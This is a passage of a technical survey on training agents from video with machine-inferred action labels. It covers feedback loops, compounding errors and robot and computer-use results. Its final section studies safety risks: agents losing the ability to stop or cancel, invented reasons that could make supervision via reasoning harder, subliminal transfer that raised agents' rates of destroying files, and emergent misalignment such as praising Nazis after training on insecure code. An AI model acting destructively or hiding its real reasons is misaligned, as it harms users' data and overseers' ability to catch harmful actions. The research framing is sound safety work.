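benefit ratio = (accuracy with machine labels − baseline accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − baseline accuracy)

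A ratio of 1 means machine labels worked as well as clean ones, and a negative ratio means they did harm. In experiments on images and text, classes that the baseline already recognized well tended to gain the most. According to the theory, this is because a group benefits only if the gain from more examples exceeds the harm from its wrong labels.

One experiment trained a detector of toxic comments with 400 clean labels. The ratio for harmless comments was 0.29 when they mentioned white people, −0.08 when they mentioned Black people and −0.14 when they mentioned Latino people. Balancing the groups and doubling the number of clean labels made all eight ratios in the study positive, although some groups gained less than before. Several ratios changed sign between setups, so the individual figures are probably noisy.

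If the pattern carries over to actions, machine labels should help a policy learn to scroll much more than they help it learn to press keys. The analogy isn't exact, because an inverse dynamics model sees later frames and can start out far more accurate than the policy. Developers could check whether the pattern carries over by calculating a benefit ratio for each action on contractors' recordings, where the true actions are available for training all three policies.

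### When feedback stays stable

Suppose an agent closes the dialog with Escape 60% of the time, and its developers sharpen its probabilities by squaring and rescaling them before it acts. Its actions then become labels for the next round of training. The table shows the share of training labels that are Escape when all of them come from the agent, and when half are clean labels from people who still press Escape 60% of the time.

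| Round | All labels from the agent | Half from the agent, half clean |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 84% | 68% |
| 3 | 96% | 71% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 73% |

Without clean labels, "Cancel" almost disappears in four rounds. With them, the share of Escape levels off at 75%, because the agent then presses Escape 90% of the time, and averaging that with the 60% in the clean labels gives 75% again. An agent that sampled without sharpening would stay at 60% in both cases, apart from chance drift.

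Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general limit of this kind. In each round of their loop, a growing dataset gains m examples with human labels and k examples with labels from the current model, and a new model trains on all of it. If a model is never more biased than its training data by more than δ, then after any number of rounds:

amplification ≤ δ · (m + k)/m

The formula follows from the long-run balance. Let B be the extra bias in the data. Machine labels make up a share k/(m + k) of the data and have an extra bias of at most B + δ, while human labels have none. So B is at most (B + δ) · k/(m + k), which simplifies to B ≤ δk/m. The model can add another δ, for a total of δ(m + k)/m. In the dialog example, sharpening raises the share of Escape by at most about 15 percentage points. With equal numbers of human and machine labels, the limit is 30 points, the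 gap between the agent's 90% and people's 60%.

The guarantee requires a steady supply of new human labels, since the limit becomes infinite when m is zero. It also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same and that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the loop on three tasks. In the first, half the images showed dogs and the rest came from nine other classes. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The model's accuracy improved by 1.6 points because the dataset had grown tenfold.

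The second task used images of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. Before any feedback, the first model classified 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when 80% of the labels were machine-generated, and to 95% when half were. Most of the amplification therefore came from the first round of training. For activities in which most of the people were men, the predictions shifted toward men.

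In the third task, the language model GPT-2 completed sentences and then trained on its own completions. One version sampled its words, and the other used beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the theoretical limit, but the limit was only an estimate in these experiments, because the researchers had to measure δ on the first model and it could have been larger later.

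*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. When models were trained repeatedly on their own output, most traits stayed the same or faded. Where a trait did grow, the growth usually disappeared when the experiment was repeated with different random seeds, and it tended to come with a collapse into repeated fragments or emoji. The researchers warn that amplification could easily occur if a company kept updating a model on user feedback that rewards a certain trait.

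Experiments of this kind need a control for the effects of further training itself. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained a small language model to predict people's occupations from their biographies. A measure of the model's performance gap between genders rose from 10.3 to 13.2 after further training on human-written text, before any model-written text was added to the data.

### Training the labeling model and the policy together

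Some methods improve the labeling model with experience from the agent it helped to train. An early example is the optional loop of Torabi and colleagues. *Sample-Efficient Unsupervised Policy Cloning from Ensemble Self-Supervised Labeled Videos* (Liu, Chen and Li, 2024) extended this idea to 16 simple video games. Its labeling model also learns directly from the expert videos, by helping a second network predict the next frame.

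With 100,000 steps of play per game, their agents averaged a score of 9.0, compared with 4.8 for the method of Torabi and colleagues. Their models also labeled expert recordings they hadn't seen more accurately, with an accuracy of 50.4% versus 32.6% in a space shooter and 33.1% versus 10.4% in a mining game.

Such loops have an important defense against confirmation bias because the labeling model learns from actions the agent really took, not from its own guesses. If the model confuses "jump" with "attack", the agent will jump where it should attack, the log will record a jump, and the next version of the model can learn the difference. But this correction works only in situations the agent reaches, as Baker and colleagues objected.

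In these loops, new experience doesn't correct the split between actions that look alike, because the logs record the agent's own habits. If the agent begins by acting at random, sampled labels keep its even split between Escape and "Cancel". With top-choice labels, a chance lead of 51 to 49 for Escape in the agent's first log is enough to label every closing dialog "Escape". The next agent then never clicks "Cancel" to close a dialog, so its log contains no examples that could reverse the error. The action that takes over may not be the one most people use.

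These loops therefore don't meet the conditions for Taori and Hashimoto's guarantee. The agent supplies new true actions in every round, but they reflect its own habits rather than the demonstrator's. The mix of situations also changes as the policy improves, and neither method samples its labels. Torabi and colleagues keep the top choice, while Liu and colleagues represent each action as a numerical code and train the policy to minimize the squared distance to it. Where the codes vary, the policy learns their average, which it translates into one action instead of a 60-to-40 mix. A loop that doesn't meet the conditions may still be stable, and higher scores and label accuracy show that Liu and colleagues' loop works well overall. But both figures could rise while a rarer way of doing something disappears.

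Mixing in logged recordings of people at every round would bring such a loop closer to the stable case, if those people have the same habits as the people in the videos.

*VeriTouch* describes two robot training systems that combine feedback loops with filtering. In TACO, a video generator produces short clips of a robot recovering from states close to failure, and a labeling model assigns actions and a progress score. The system selects clips with a high predicted gain, and the policy trains on them in repeated rounds. If the labeling model overrates one kind of recovery, the filter will favor it each time. The other system, EVA, uses an inverse dynamics model to infer actions from a video generator's clips, and rewards the generator when those actions are smooth and within the robot's speed limits. This should make the clips easier to carry out, but it may also make abrupt movements rarer,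 including useful ones such as a quick stop.

Evidence from robots that train on their own attempts is mixed. *SIME* (2025) warns that a policy trained this way can easily collapse to a single method for a task, and it adds deliberate exploration to prevent this. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) checked for a related failure, in which a policy keeps collecting data from starting positions it has already mastered. The measured range of starting positions from which its robot succeeded grew from 79.7 to 94.5 over three rounds. That rules out a narrowing of starting positions, but the robot could still have come to use fewer methods.

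## How label errors grow when the agent acts on its own

An imitation agent's actions affect what it sees next, so one mistake can put it in a situation its training data doesn't cover, where a second mistake is more likely. Errors don't compound this way in an image classifier, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't change which photograph it receives next.

If an agent has a 1% chance per step of making an error that ruins the task, it fails 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% of tasks that last 100 steps. Many tasks are longer. Baker and colleagues report that a proficient Minecraft player takes about 970 actions to make a crafting table. Over that many steps, an agent with a 0.1% chance of such an error per step would fail 62% of the time, and one with a 0.01% chance would fail 9% of the time.

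Most errors aren't fatal, because a player who turns too far can turn back. How much errors grow depends on how much harm each one does and whether the agent has learned to recover.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. A simple version of the argument assumes that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given situation. At each step of the demonstrator's recordings, the policy chooses a different action with probability at most ε. The task lasts H steps, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1.

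1. Until its first mistake, the agent has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in situations the recordings cover. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε.
2. After that mistake, the recordings give no guarantee about the agent's behavior. In the worst case it pays the full cost of every remaining step, H − t + 1 in all.
3. Adding this up over all steps gives:

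extra cost ≤ Σ ε · (H − t + 1) = ε · H(H + 1)/2

With an error rate ε of 1% and a task length H of 100 steps, the bound is 50.5 lost steps. A classifier with the same error rate would average one mistake per 100 examples. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the bound. If no single mistake can add more than k lost steps, the bound falls to εHk, which grows in proportion to the task's length.

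Applying the bound to wrong labels requires one further inference. In the bound, ε is the share of steps on which the policy disagrees with the demonstrator, but developers can measure only how often it disagrees with the machine labels. If the policy disagrees with the labels on a share d of steps, and a share e of the labels is wrong, then ε is at most d + e. More video can reduce d, but if the labeling errors are systematic, the policy learns them and ε stays close to e.

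Wrong labels also leave the agent without guidance after the mistake. The recording shows only what followed the player's correct action, so when the agent takes the wrong action, it ends up in a situation the player never reached. If the player had actually made that mistake, the recording would at least show what they did next.

### When longer tasks don't make cloning harder

The quadratic bound is a worst case. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, describe an earlier result in which the length of the task drops out entirely. It applies to cloning with log loss, the −log π(a | s) that most of the systems in this field minimize. If the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, then with probability 1 − δ:

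D² ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recordings and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much the agent's complete attempts differ from the demonstrator's. If complete attempts are scored from 0 to 1 by any rule, the agent's average score is at most D below the demonstrator's. With a million candidate policies and δ = 1%, about 3,700 recordings bring D down to 0.1, whether each recording lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

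This works because adding up the log losses over a recording gives the negative log of the probability that the policy assigns to the whole recording. A policy that errs on 1% of steps gives a correct 100-step recording only 37% of the probability that a perfect policy would, and a 1,000-step recording 0.004%. The same error rate therefore adds more to the total loss on longer recordings, which offsets the greater harm those errors do in longer tasks.

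The guarantee assumes that the recorded actions are the ones the demonstrator took. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong and the policy learns them perfectly. An agent that samples its actions then departs from the demonstrator at least once in 63% of 100-step tasks, and more video does not reduce that figure. Machine labels can even describe events that no policy could produce, however large its network, such as a dialog box that closes while the person "waits".

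Rohatgi and colleagues studied a related failure, in which no policy available to the learner matches the demonstrator. They found problems where the best available policy has a squared distance of ε² from the demonstrator, but cloning picks one with a squared distance on the order of ε²H, up to a ceiling. Ignoring constants, a squared distance of 0.001 becomes 0.1 when H is 100 steps. Another estimator avoids this growth but needs too much computation to be practical. They also proved that no method that minimizes a sum of per-step losses can avoid a factor of about H in general.

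In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that a learner too limited to match correct data must make some mistakes and therefore needs to interact with its environment, which cloning from video doesn't allow. Their results assume the data is correct, so applying them to incorrect data is an inference.

### Noisy labels and noisy demonstrators

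The closest theory to labeling errors comes from Sriraman and colleagues, who studied demonstrators that take a wrong action with probability η. They proved that the number of recordings needed to match the clean demonstrator grows roughly as (1 − η)^−(H + 2), where H is the length of the task. This growth is exponential in H once η is above about 1/H. No method that learns only from recordings can do better in general, even if it is given the error rate and the wrong actions to expect. If the demonstrator can instead comment on the agent's own attempts, the amount of data needed grows only with H².

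A likely reason is that few recordings show a whole task done correctly. When 10% of the demonstrator's actions are wrong, about 1 in 194 recordings of a 50-step task contains no mistake, compared with about 1 in 38,000 for a 100-step task. The learner's training data therefore has very few examples of the later steps of a correct performance.

This exponential growth in the data needed should not occur when a machine labels video of a competent player, because every recording still shows correct play to the end, though Sriraman and colleagues don't cover that case. Developers who know the error rates can correct for them one step at a time, which requires only the much smaller increase in data calculated earlier for random errors.

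If label errors aren't corrected for, an agent that samples its actions from what it learned will repeat those errors as often as they appear in the labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong and any wrong action causes the task to fail, the agent would complete a 50-step task about once in 194 attempts, even though the person in the video never failed.

### Errors in continuous actions

A policy can come close to a demonstrator's joint angle or mouse movement but will almost never match it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this undermines both earlier guarantees, which depend on exact matches being possible. Rounding actions to a grid, as the Minecraft policy does with its bins for mouse movement, makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error can compound.

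Their main result is that errors can grow exponentially even when the demonstrator is smooth and consistent and disturbances in the physical system die out. In the tasks they constructed, the policy's error when it acts is at least on the order of 1.05^H times its error on the recordings, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result holds for any training method, provided the policy learns only from recordings, responds smoothly to the current state alone, and has no randomness that varies with the state.

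The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilize the other, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate the demonstrator. In a simulation of such a system, policies that acted randomly or did nothing had larger errors at first than every learned policy, but did better in the long run.

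*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that executing several predicted actions before observing again prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable by itself. Many robots come close to this condition, because a low-level controller steers the hand to the position the policy outputs. For unstable systems, developers also have to change the recordings, for example by adding small random disturbances while the expert acts.

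All of this holds with correct labels, when the exponential factor multiplies an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Systematic labeling errors don't shrink with more data, so a larger dataset wouldn't compensate for a longer task.

A constant offset is less dangerous than this may suggest. Take a policy that always does what the demonstrator would do, plus a fixed error b. If the demonstrator's corrections leave at most a fraction ρ of any disturbance after each step, the definition of stability that Simchowitz and colleagues use implies:

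deviation ≤ C · b / (1 − ρ)

The constant C is at least 1 and depends on the system. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a 2-millimeter offset at every step moves a robot's hand at most 20 millimeters off course, however long the task. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 millimeters would produce a typical deviation of 4.6 millimeters in the simplest such system, because they partly cancel. If nothing corrected the deviations, the offset would add up to 200 millimeters after 100 steps, and the random errors would typically add up to about 20.

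Scale errors can do more harm because they also change the agent's corrections. Suppose a player removes 70% of the remaining aiming error with each mouse movement. An agent that makes the same movements 3.1 times too large covers 217% of the distance to the target, so each movement leaves it 17% farther away than before. After ten movements, it is almost five times as far from the target as when it started. Choi and colleagues found scale errors of about this size in Battlefield 6. If the inferred movements there were too small instead of too large, an agent trained on them would only be slow to reach the target.

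### Missing labels for recovery moves

The bound εHk is lower when the agent recovers from its errors quickly. For example, an agent might open a wrong menu once in 1,000 steps on average, during a task of 1,000 steps. The bound is 5 lost steps if it closes the menu within five steps, and about 500 if it never does.

Skilled people make few mistakes, so recordings of them contain few examples of recovery. Zhang and colleagues point out that an expert's normal performance may not show the corrections that matter most for preventing compounding errors. Adding disturbances while the expert acts lets the recordings show how the expert gets back on course. In simulations of a running "cheetah" and a humanoid, policies cloned from such recordings did about as well as or better than policies trained by repeatedly consulting the expert.

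Labeling errors can remove many of the few recovery examples in the data. On a computer, recovering often means pressing Escape or an undo shortcut, and the VideoAgentTrek detector missed 92% of key presses. If it misses recovery moves as often, the agent gets almost no examples of how to undo a mistake, yet the loss barely lowers overall recall. This inference combines two separate findings. A direct test would delete the recovery labels from a clean dataset and compare agents trained with and without them on tasks that start with something already wrong.

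### Late labels and repeated actions

Slightly late labels can also do more harm than you would expect from their accuracy. The effects below are inferred from how cloning works rather than shown by experiments.

The Minecraft data runs at 20 frames per second, so a label one frame late is 50 milliseconds late. Suppose a player keeps a crosshair on a target by removing the whole aiming error in each frame. A policy that remembers earlier frames can fit the late labels perfectly by responding to the error in the previous frame. When the policy acts on its own, it corrects errors it has already corrected. If it starts one unit off target, its error in successive frames is 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then 1 again, so it never settles. If the player removes only half the error per frame, the policy trained on late labels does settle, but more slowly than the player.

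Late labels can also let the policy infer an action from its effect. Suppose a key press opens the inventory in the next frame, and the labeling model assigns the key press to that frame. The policy can then predict the label from the fact that the inventory has just opened. It will do well on held-out video with the same delay, but in the game it will not press the key until the inventory opens, and the inventory will not open until the key is pressed. The effect is the same as letting the policy see later frames during training.

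Even correctly timed labels can teach a policy to repeat itself. Chopping a log takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions, so a policy that continues whatever it seems to be doing is right on 59 of them. The image often shows what the previous action was, for example through a swinging arm. An agent that learned only this rule would never start chopping on its own and would never stop if something made it start.

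Labeling errors can make an agent more likely to learn the shortcut of repeating its last action. If players change what they are pressing in 4% of frames, repeating the last action is right 96% of the time. If the labeling model misses half of those changes because it overlooks brief key presses, repeating the last action matches the labels 98% of the time. Labels that flicker on and off would have the opposite effect. The early Minecraft policy's idleness fits this pattern, though predicting the keys separately may also explain it.

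### What the Minecraft agent can and can't show

The Minecraft agent made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the contractors made 5.44, about 29 times as many. A 0.35% chance per action of a mistake that ruins the attempt could produce this gap, if the agent attempted as many tables as the contractors and each table took 970 actions. The labeling model was wrong about 9% of the time on key presses, though few of those errors would ruin an attempt.

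But the gap doesn't show that label errors were responsible. Nobody told the agent to make crafting tables. It imitated many kinds of players at every stage of the game, and many of them were presumably exploring or building something else. The contractors were also proficient players. Even with perfect labels, an agent trained on those videos might have made far fewer tables than the contractors, and its ordinary learning errors would still have compounded.

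Results from further training support this caution. After more cloning on narrower sets of recordings, the agent could make stone tools, which takes people about 2,790 actions. It could therefore carry out long sequences once the data concentrated on them. One set had machine labels and the other came from contractors, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of the labels either.

The policy's loss is no better a guide to how well the agent plays. The loss rose on the contractors' recordings, as described earlier, but the agent did not play noticeably worse. Loss averages over every frame the contractors recorded, whereas crafting depends on a few decisions in situations the agent reaches on its own. Loss can also rise when the policy comes to favor one of two equally good choices. If contractors turn left and right equally often at a fork, a policy that shifts from 50–50 to 90–10 raises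 its loss there from 0.69 to 1.20 without becoming worse at crafting.

Training one policy on logged labels and another on machine labels for the same recordings, as suggested earlier for FDM-1, would isolate the effect of label errors. Testing both policies on tasks of different lengths would also show whether the effect compounds. If it does, the gap in their performance should widen as the tasks get longer.

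### Inverse dynamics errors in a working robot

In *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failures of their robot system, DeFI, on CALVIN, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. DeFI uses one model to predict how the scene should change and an inverse dynamics model to infer the movements that would produce the change. The researchers attributed 62% of the failures to the prediction and 38% to inverse dynamics. In the second group, the robot misplaced an object, missed its grasp or hit something even though the predicted scene was accurate.

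They also tested weaker inverse dynamics models. CALVIN gives the robot five tasks in a row, so the results show how small differences grow.

| Inverse dynamics model | Completed the first task | Completed all five |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 97.9% | 81.2% |
| Full version without pretraining | 96.0% | 71.2% |
| Standard transformer | 97.6% | 73.6% |
| Simple network | 89.6% | 48.8% |

The transformer was 0.3 percentage points behind the full version on the first task and 7.6 points behind over all five. The researchers say that the transformer accumulates errors. The full version succeeded on the first task 97.9% of the time. At that rate on every task, it would have completed all five 90% of the time, but it did worse. The later tasks may have been harder, or the earlier ones may have left the robot in less familiar positions.

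The 38% figure doesn't apply to agents trained on machine labels, because DeFI's inverse dynamics model chose the robot's actions live and didn't label training data. Each of its errors therefore directly affected a movement. When such a model labels video instead, much of its random error averages out before the policy acts. The figure also depends on the quality of the prediction model. If that model were better, inverse dynamics would account for a larger share of the remaining failures, even if its own accuracy stayed the same.

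## How safety-relevant behavior could be distorted or introduced

An agent that works unattended has to stop when it has finished, cancel mistaken commands, undo damage and avoid changing anything it wasn't asked to change. Errors in action labels could weaken these behaviors or introduce harmful ones. The experiments described so far measured how well agents trained on machine labels complete their tasks, but none directly tested whether label errors make an agent less safe. Evidence for the five most plausible ways this could happen is partial or indirect.

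| What could happen | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent loses actions such as stopping and canceling | Partly measured: some labels are missing, and one agent got worse at stopping, but the link is inferred |
| The agent takes on the habits of the people who made the logged recordings | Inferred |
| The agent learns invented reasons for wrong actions | Inferred |
| The agent picks up traits from the labeling model | Shown in a related setting: models that learn from another model's text |
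| Bad labels in one area make the agent behave badly in general | Shown in a related setting: chat models trained on deliberately bad answers |

### Losing the actions that stop, undo or check

Stopping, waiting and checking often leave nothing on the screen for a labeling model to detect. The 1.5 million labels that Lu and colleagues produced from YouTube tutorials cover nine types of action, from left clicks (67% of the total) to sideways scrolls, but they don't include waiting or declaring a task finished.

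An agent trained on labeled video and then on clean human demonstrations was worse at stopping than a version trained only on the same demonstrations. The comparison used AgentNetBench, a benchmark of recorded tasks that measures whether an agent chooses an acceptable next action.

| Correct action | Before training | Clean data only | Labeled video, then clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 40.2% | 67.1% | 76.7% |
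| Keyboard shortcut | 25.0% | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| End the task | 18.8% | 58.8% | 23.7% |
| All actions | 38.5% | 64.1% | 69.3% |

Among the actions with figures for both versions of the agent, ending the task is the only one that video training made worse. A likely cause is that the tutorials had no label marking the end of the task. The average tutorial yielded 39 steps, so the agent saw many examples of continuing before it saw any of stopping. But Lu and colleagues didn't test this explanation or report how many of the benchmark's steps called for stopping. Developers could test it by adding a "finished" label to the end of each tutorial and retraining the agent.

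A tendency to keep going may also have helped the agent. On a benchmark of live desktop tasks, its success rate rose from 14.1% to 15.8% when the limit was raised from 20 steps to 50, though the 15.8% comes from a single run. The version without video stayed at about 9.3%. Continuing is useful while a task is unfinished, but after that, further steps cannot improve the result and may spoil it, for example by submitting a form twice.

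Canceling and undoing usually do change the screen, but people often do them from the keyboard, where labels are least reliable. A canceled command has to pass through several steps before it affects the agent:

1. Someone in a video presses a key to cancel. How often this happens in the tutorials is unknown.
2. The detector has to notice the key press. It found 8% of key presses in its test, compared with 76% of clicks.
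3. A second model has to identify the key. Reviewers accepted 36% of its answers for key presses and 71% for clicks. Multiplying the two rates gives about 29 correct labels per 1,000 key presses and 540 per 1,000 clicks.
4. The policy learns from the labels that remain. In the earlier dialog example, it almost stopped pressing Escape.
5. Clean demonstrations may then restore some of the loss. Nobody has measured how much they restore for canceling or undoing.

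The multiplication in the third step is rough because the two rates come from different recordings. Key presses also make up 9.4% of the labels in the finished dataset, but only 1% of the events the detector reported in its test. Tutorials may contain more key presses than the test recordings did, or the second model, which also predicts the type of action, may have relabeled other events as key presses.

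The agent's accuracy on keyboard shortcuts rose after video training, so labeled video didn't harm shortcut use in general. Undo and cancel could still be exceptions. Any loss of canceling would also depend on whether people cancel with the keyboard or the mouse, because a click on "Cancel" is as visible as a click on "OK". A direct test would compare how often agents with and without video training cancel a dialog that is about to delete the wrong file.

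Waiting and checking can disappear from the training data even when every label is correct. This happens when developers delete idle frames, but also when they don't record timing. Lu and colleagues stored a screenshot for each action but not how long the person had looked at it, so someone who reads a warning for ten seconds before clicking "OK" produces almost the same training example as someone who clicks immediately.

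### Taking on the habits of the people who made the logs

When several actions look alike on screen, the policy learns which one to take from the people in the logged recordings, as in the earlier example of contractors who discarded changes to practice files. The same could happen with other pairs of safe and destructive actions, such as archiving and deleting an email.

The people in the logged recordings are often not the people in the videos, so their habits seem likely to differ. Lu and colleagues trained their labeling models on logged demonstrations from OpenCUA, a project that records people using computers, and then applied the models to YouTube tutorials. People recording for a dataset may click through warnings because they have nothing to lose on that machine. Tutorial makers may be more careful, or may skip precautions to save time, so the habits in the logs could make an agent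 more or less cautious.

The logs used to train a labeling model influence its labels only where the video leaves real doubt about which action was taken. To measure this influence, researchers could train one labeling model on logs from people told to work carefully and another on logs from people told to hurry, then have both label the same videos. Any consistent difference in how often agents trained on the two sets of labels delete files, overwrite work or grant permissions would come from the logs.

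### Learning invented reasons for wrong actions

Lu and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5 write an inner monologue for each inferred action, to give the agent examples of reasoning as well as acting. GPT-5 received the action, screenshots from before and after it, and a transcript of the person's speech from one minute before to one minute after. It had to write four to eight first-person sentences explaining what the person wanted and why they acted at that moment.

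GPT-5 was instructed to trust the screenshots over the speech, avoid hedging, and give an answer for every action, with no way to report that an action looked wrong. It therefore gives reasons for wrong actions too. Reviewers rejected the details of 34% of the actions they checked. At that rate, about 520,000 of the 1.52 million steps would have a monologue explaining something the person didn't do.

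Suppose someone closes a document and saves the changes, but the labeling model records "Don't save". GPT-5 might then write a monologue saying that the changes were only a test and aren't worth keeping. The monologue comes before the action in the training data, so the agent learns to produce the reason first and then an action that fits it. The agent may also generalize more widely from the reason than from the action alone. An agent that learns to click at one position can use that in one dialog, but if it learns that recent changes don't matter, it could discard work in any program.

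The monologues may also contain knowledge that the person didn't have yet. GPT-5 was given the next screen and what the person said afterward, and was told to summarize what changed. An agent doesn't have the next screen when it acts, so if it learns to write the same way, it may predict results with more confidence than it should.

GPT-5 wrote each reason to fit an action that the labeling model had already chosen, so an agent trained on these reasons might learn to give a plausible justification for whatever it is about to do. That could make the agent harder to supervise for developers who read its reasoning to catch harmful actions before they happen.

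All of these effects are inferred, and the monologues could also make an agent safer. GPT-5 may sometimes have described what happened on the screen correctly despite a wrong label. It was also instructed to say what the person expected to verify or do next, which could teach an agent to check its results. Lu and colleagues cite earlier systems that improved with such reasoning, but their own experiments varied the amount of video, not the monologues. Researchers could test the monologues' effect by training agents on the same actions with no monologues, with all of them, and with only those for actions that a reviewer had confirmed.

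### Picking up traits from the labeling model

A model can pass on a trait to another model through outputs that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers, train a "student" model on the rest, then ask the student about its favorite animal. The student often names cats more than it did before training.

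The effect can be large but fragile. When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best case with the model's default instructions. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model instead of changing all its weights. The effect faded when the add-on was very small or very large and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared if the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing.

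The original explanation depends on shared initialization, where the teacher and student start from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training on the teacher's outputs then moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. They found that starting from the same weights isn't strictly necessary but makes the effect much stronger.

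When teacher and student came from the same small language model, 97% of the students preferred the target animal more than any control did, and their median increase was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, only 19% of students preferred it more than every control did, and their median increase was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two larger models from different families.

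Some labeling systems meet the condition of shared initialization. Lu and colleagues started their labeling models and their agent from the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, they trained all the weights, and doing so removed the effect in experiments by Nief and colleagues. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with all the weights trained, but in a model about one fortieth the size. p(doom) trained its labeling model from Qwen3-VL-8B with LoRA, so an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B would also meet the condition. The Minecraft system probably doesn't meet it, because its labeling model and policy have different first layers and apparently began from separate random weights.

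Subliminal transfer from a labeling model to a policy is possible but probably weak, even if both start from the same model. The teacher also needs a trait that the student lacks. Both already have any trait of the original model, so only what the labeling model learned from the logged recordings could be new. Its outputs also leave less room for a hidden signal than lists of random numbers do, since most labels have to match what happened in the video.

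The transferred trait may not be the one a developer would expect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, the model on which p(doom)'s labeling model is built. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved cats, students named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. Students of a teacher that hated cats still did so in 39% of answers. The students had mostly learned the topic, not the teacher's attitude toward it. If actions worked the same way, a labeling model that had learned to avoid deleting files might even make a policy more inclined to delete them.

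In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, such as producing reports. The researchers removed every plan that mentioned a destructive tool or contained words such as "delete" or "wipe", and trained student agents on the rest. They tested the students on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where deletion was one of many options.

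In the most realistic version of the test, the agents could investigate first and their commands took effect.

| Agent | Chose a destructive action first | Destroyed something by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-prone teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything, so the change affected their default behavior. Results varied widely between training runs. In a simpler test, where agents only wrote a plan, three students of the deletion-prone teacher chose destruction first in 9%, 38% and 60% of trials, compared with 1% for the original model. The average increase was 34 percentage points when teacher and student started from the same model, but 9 points when a Llama model taught a Qwen model.

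Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what passed the preference to the students. One possibility is the filter, which removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans and so changed which tasks the students saw. Developers often discard uncertain action labels, which could have a similar effect. A reviewer who checks the remaining labels one at a time could approve all of them and still miss a pattern in which ones were discarded. When the researchers had another model check the plans that passed the filter, it removed only 1 of 1,200, and the students were no safer.

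This experiment doesn't show that labeling models pass on such preferences. The researchers gave the teacher its bias on purpose, and the teacher chose its own actions, whereas a labeling model describes what someone else did.

### Broad changes from narrow bad data

Training a model to do one thing badly can change its behavior in unrelated areas. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that process images as well as text.

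Training on wrong answers can cause misalignment even when the answers aren't about code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found this with incorrect answers about health, law, car repair, mathematics and science. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When they mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. Reviewers rejected 34% of the actions inferred by Lu and colleagues' system, which is above the figure for health answers but below the one for code.

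But most labeling errors don't closely resemble those answers. Wang and colleagues had a model write incorrect answers on purpose, so the errors had a common character. Labeling errors are a mixture of missed keys, misplaced clicks and misread words, and few of them would suggest that the person wanted to cause harm. When Wang and colleagues trained models on ordinary text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if training had made the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

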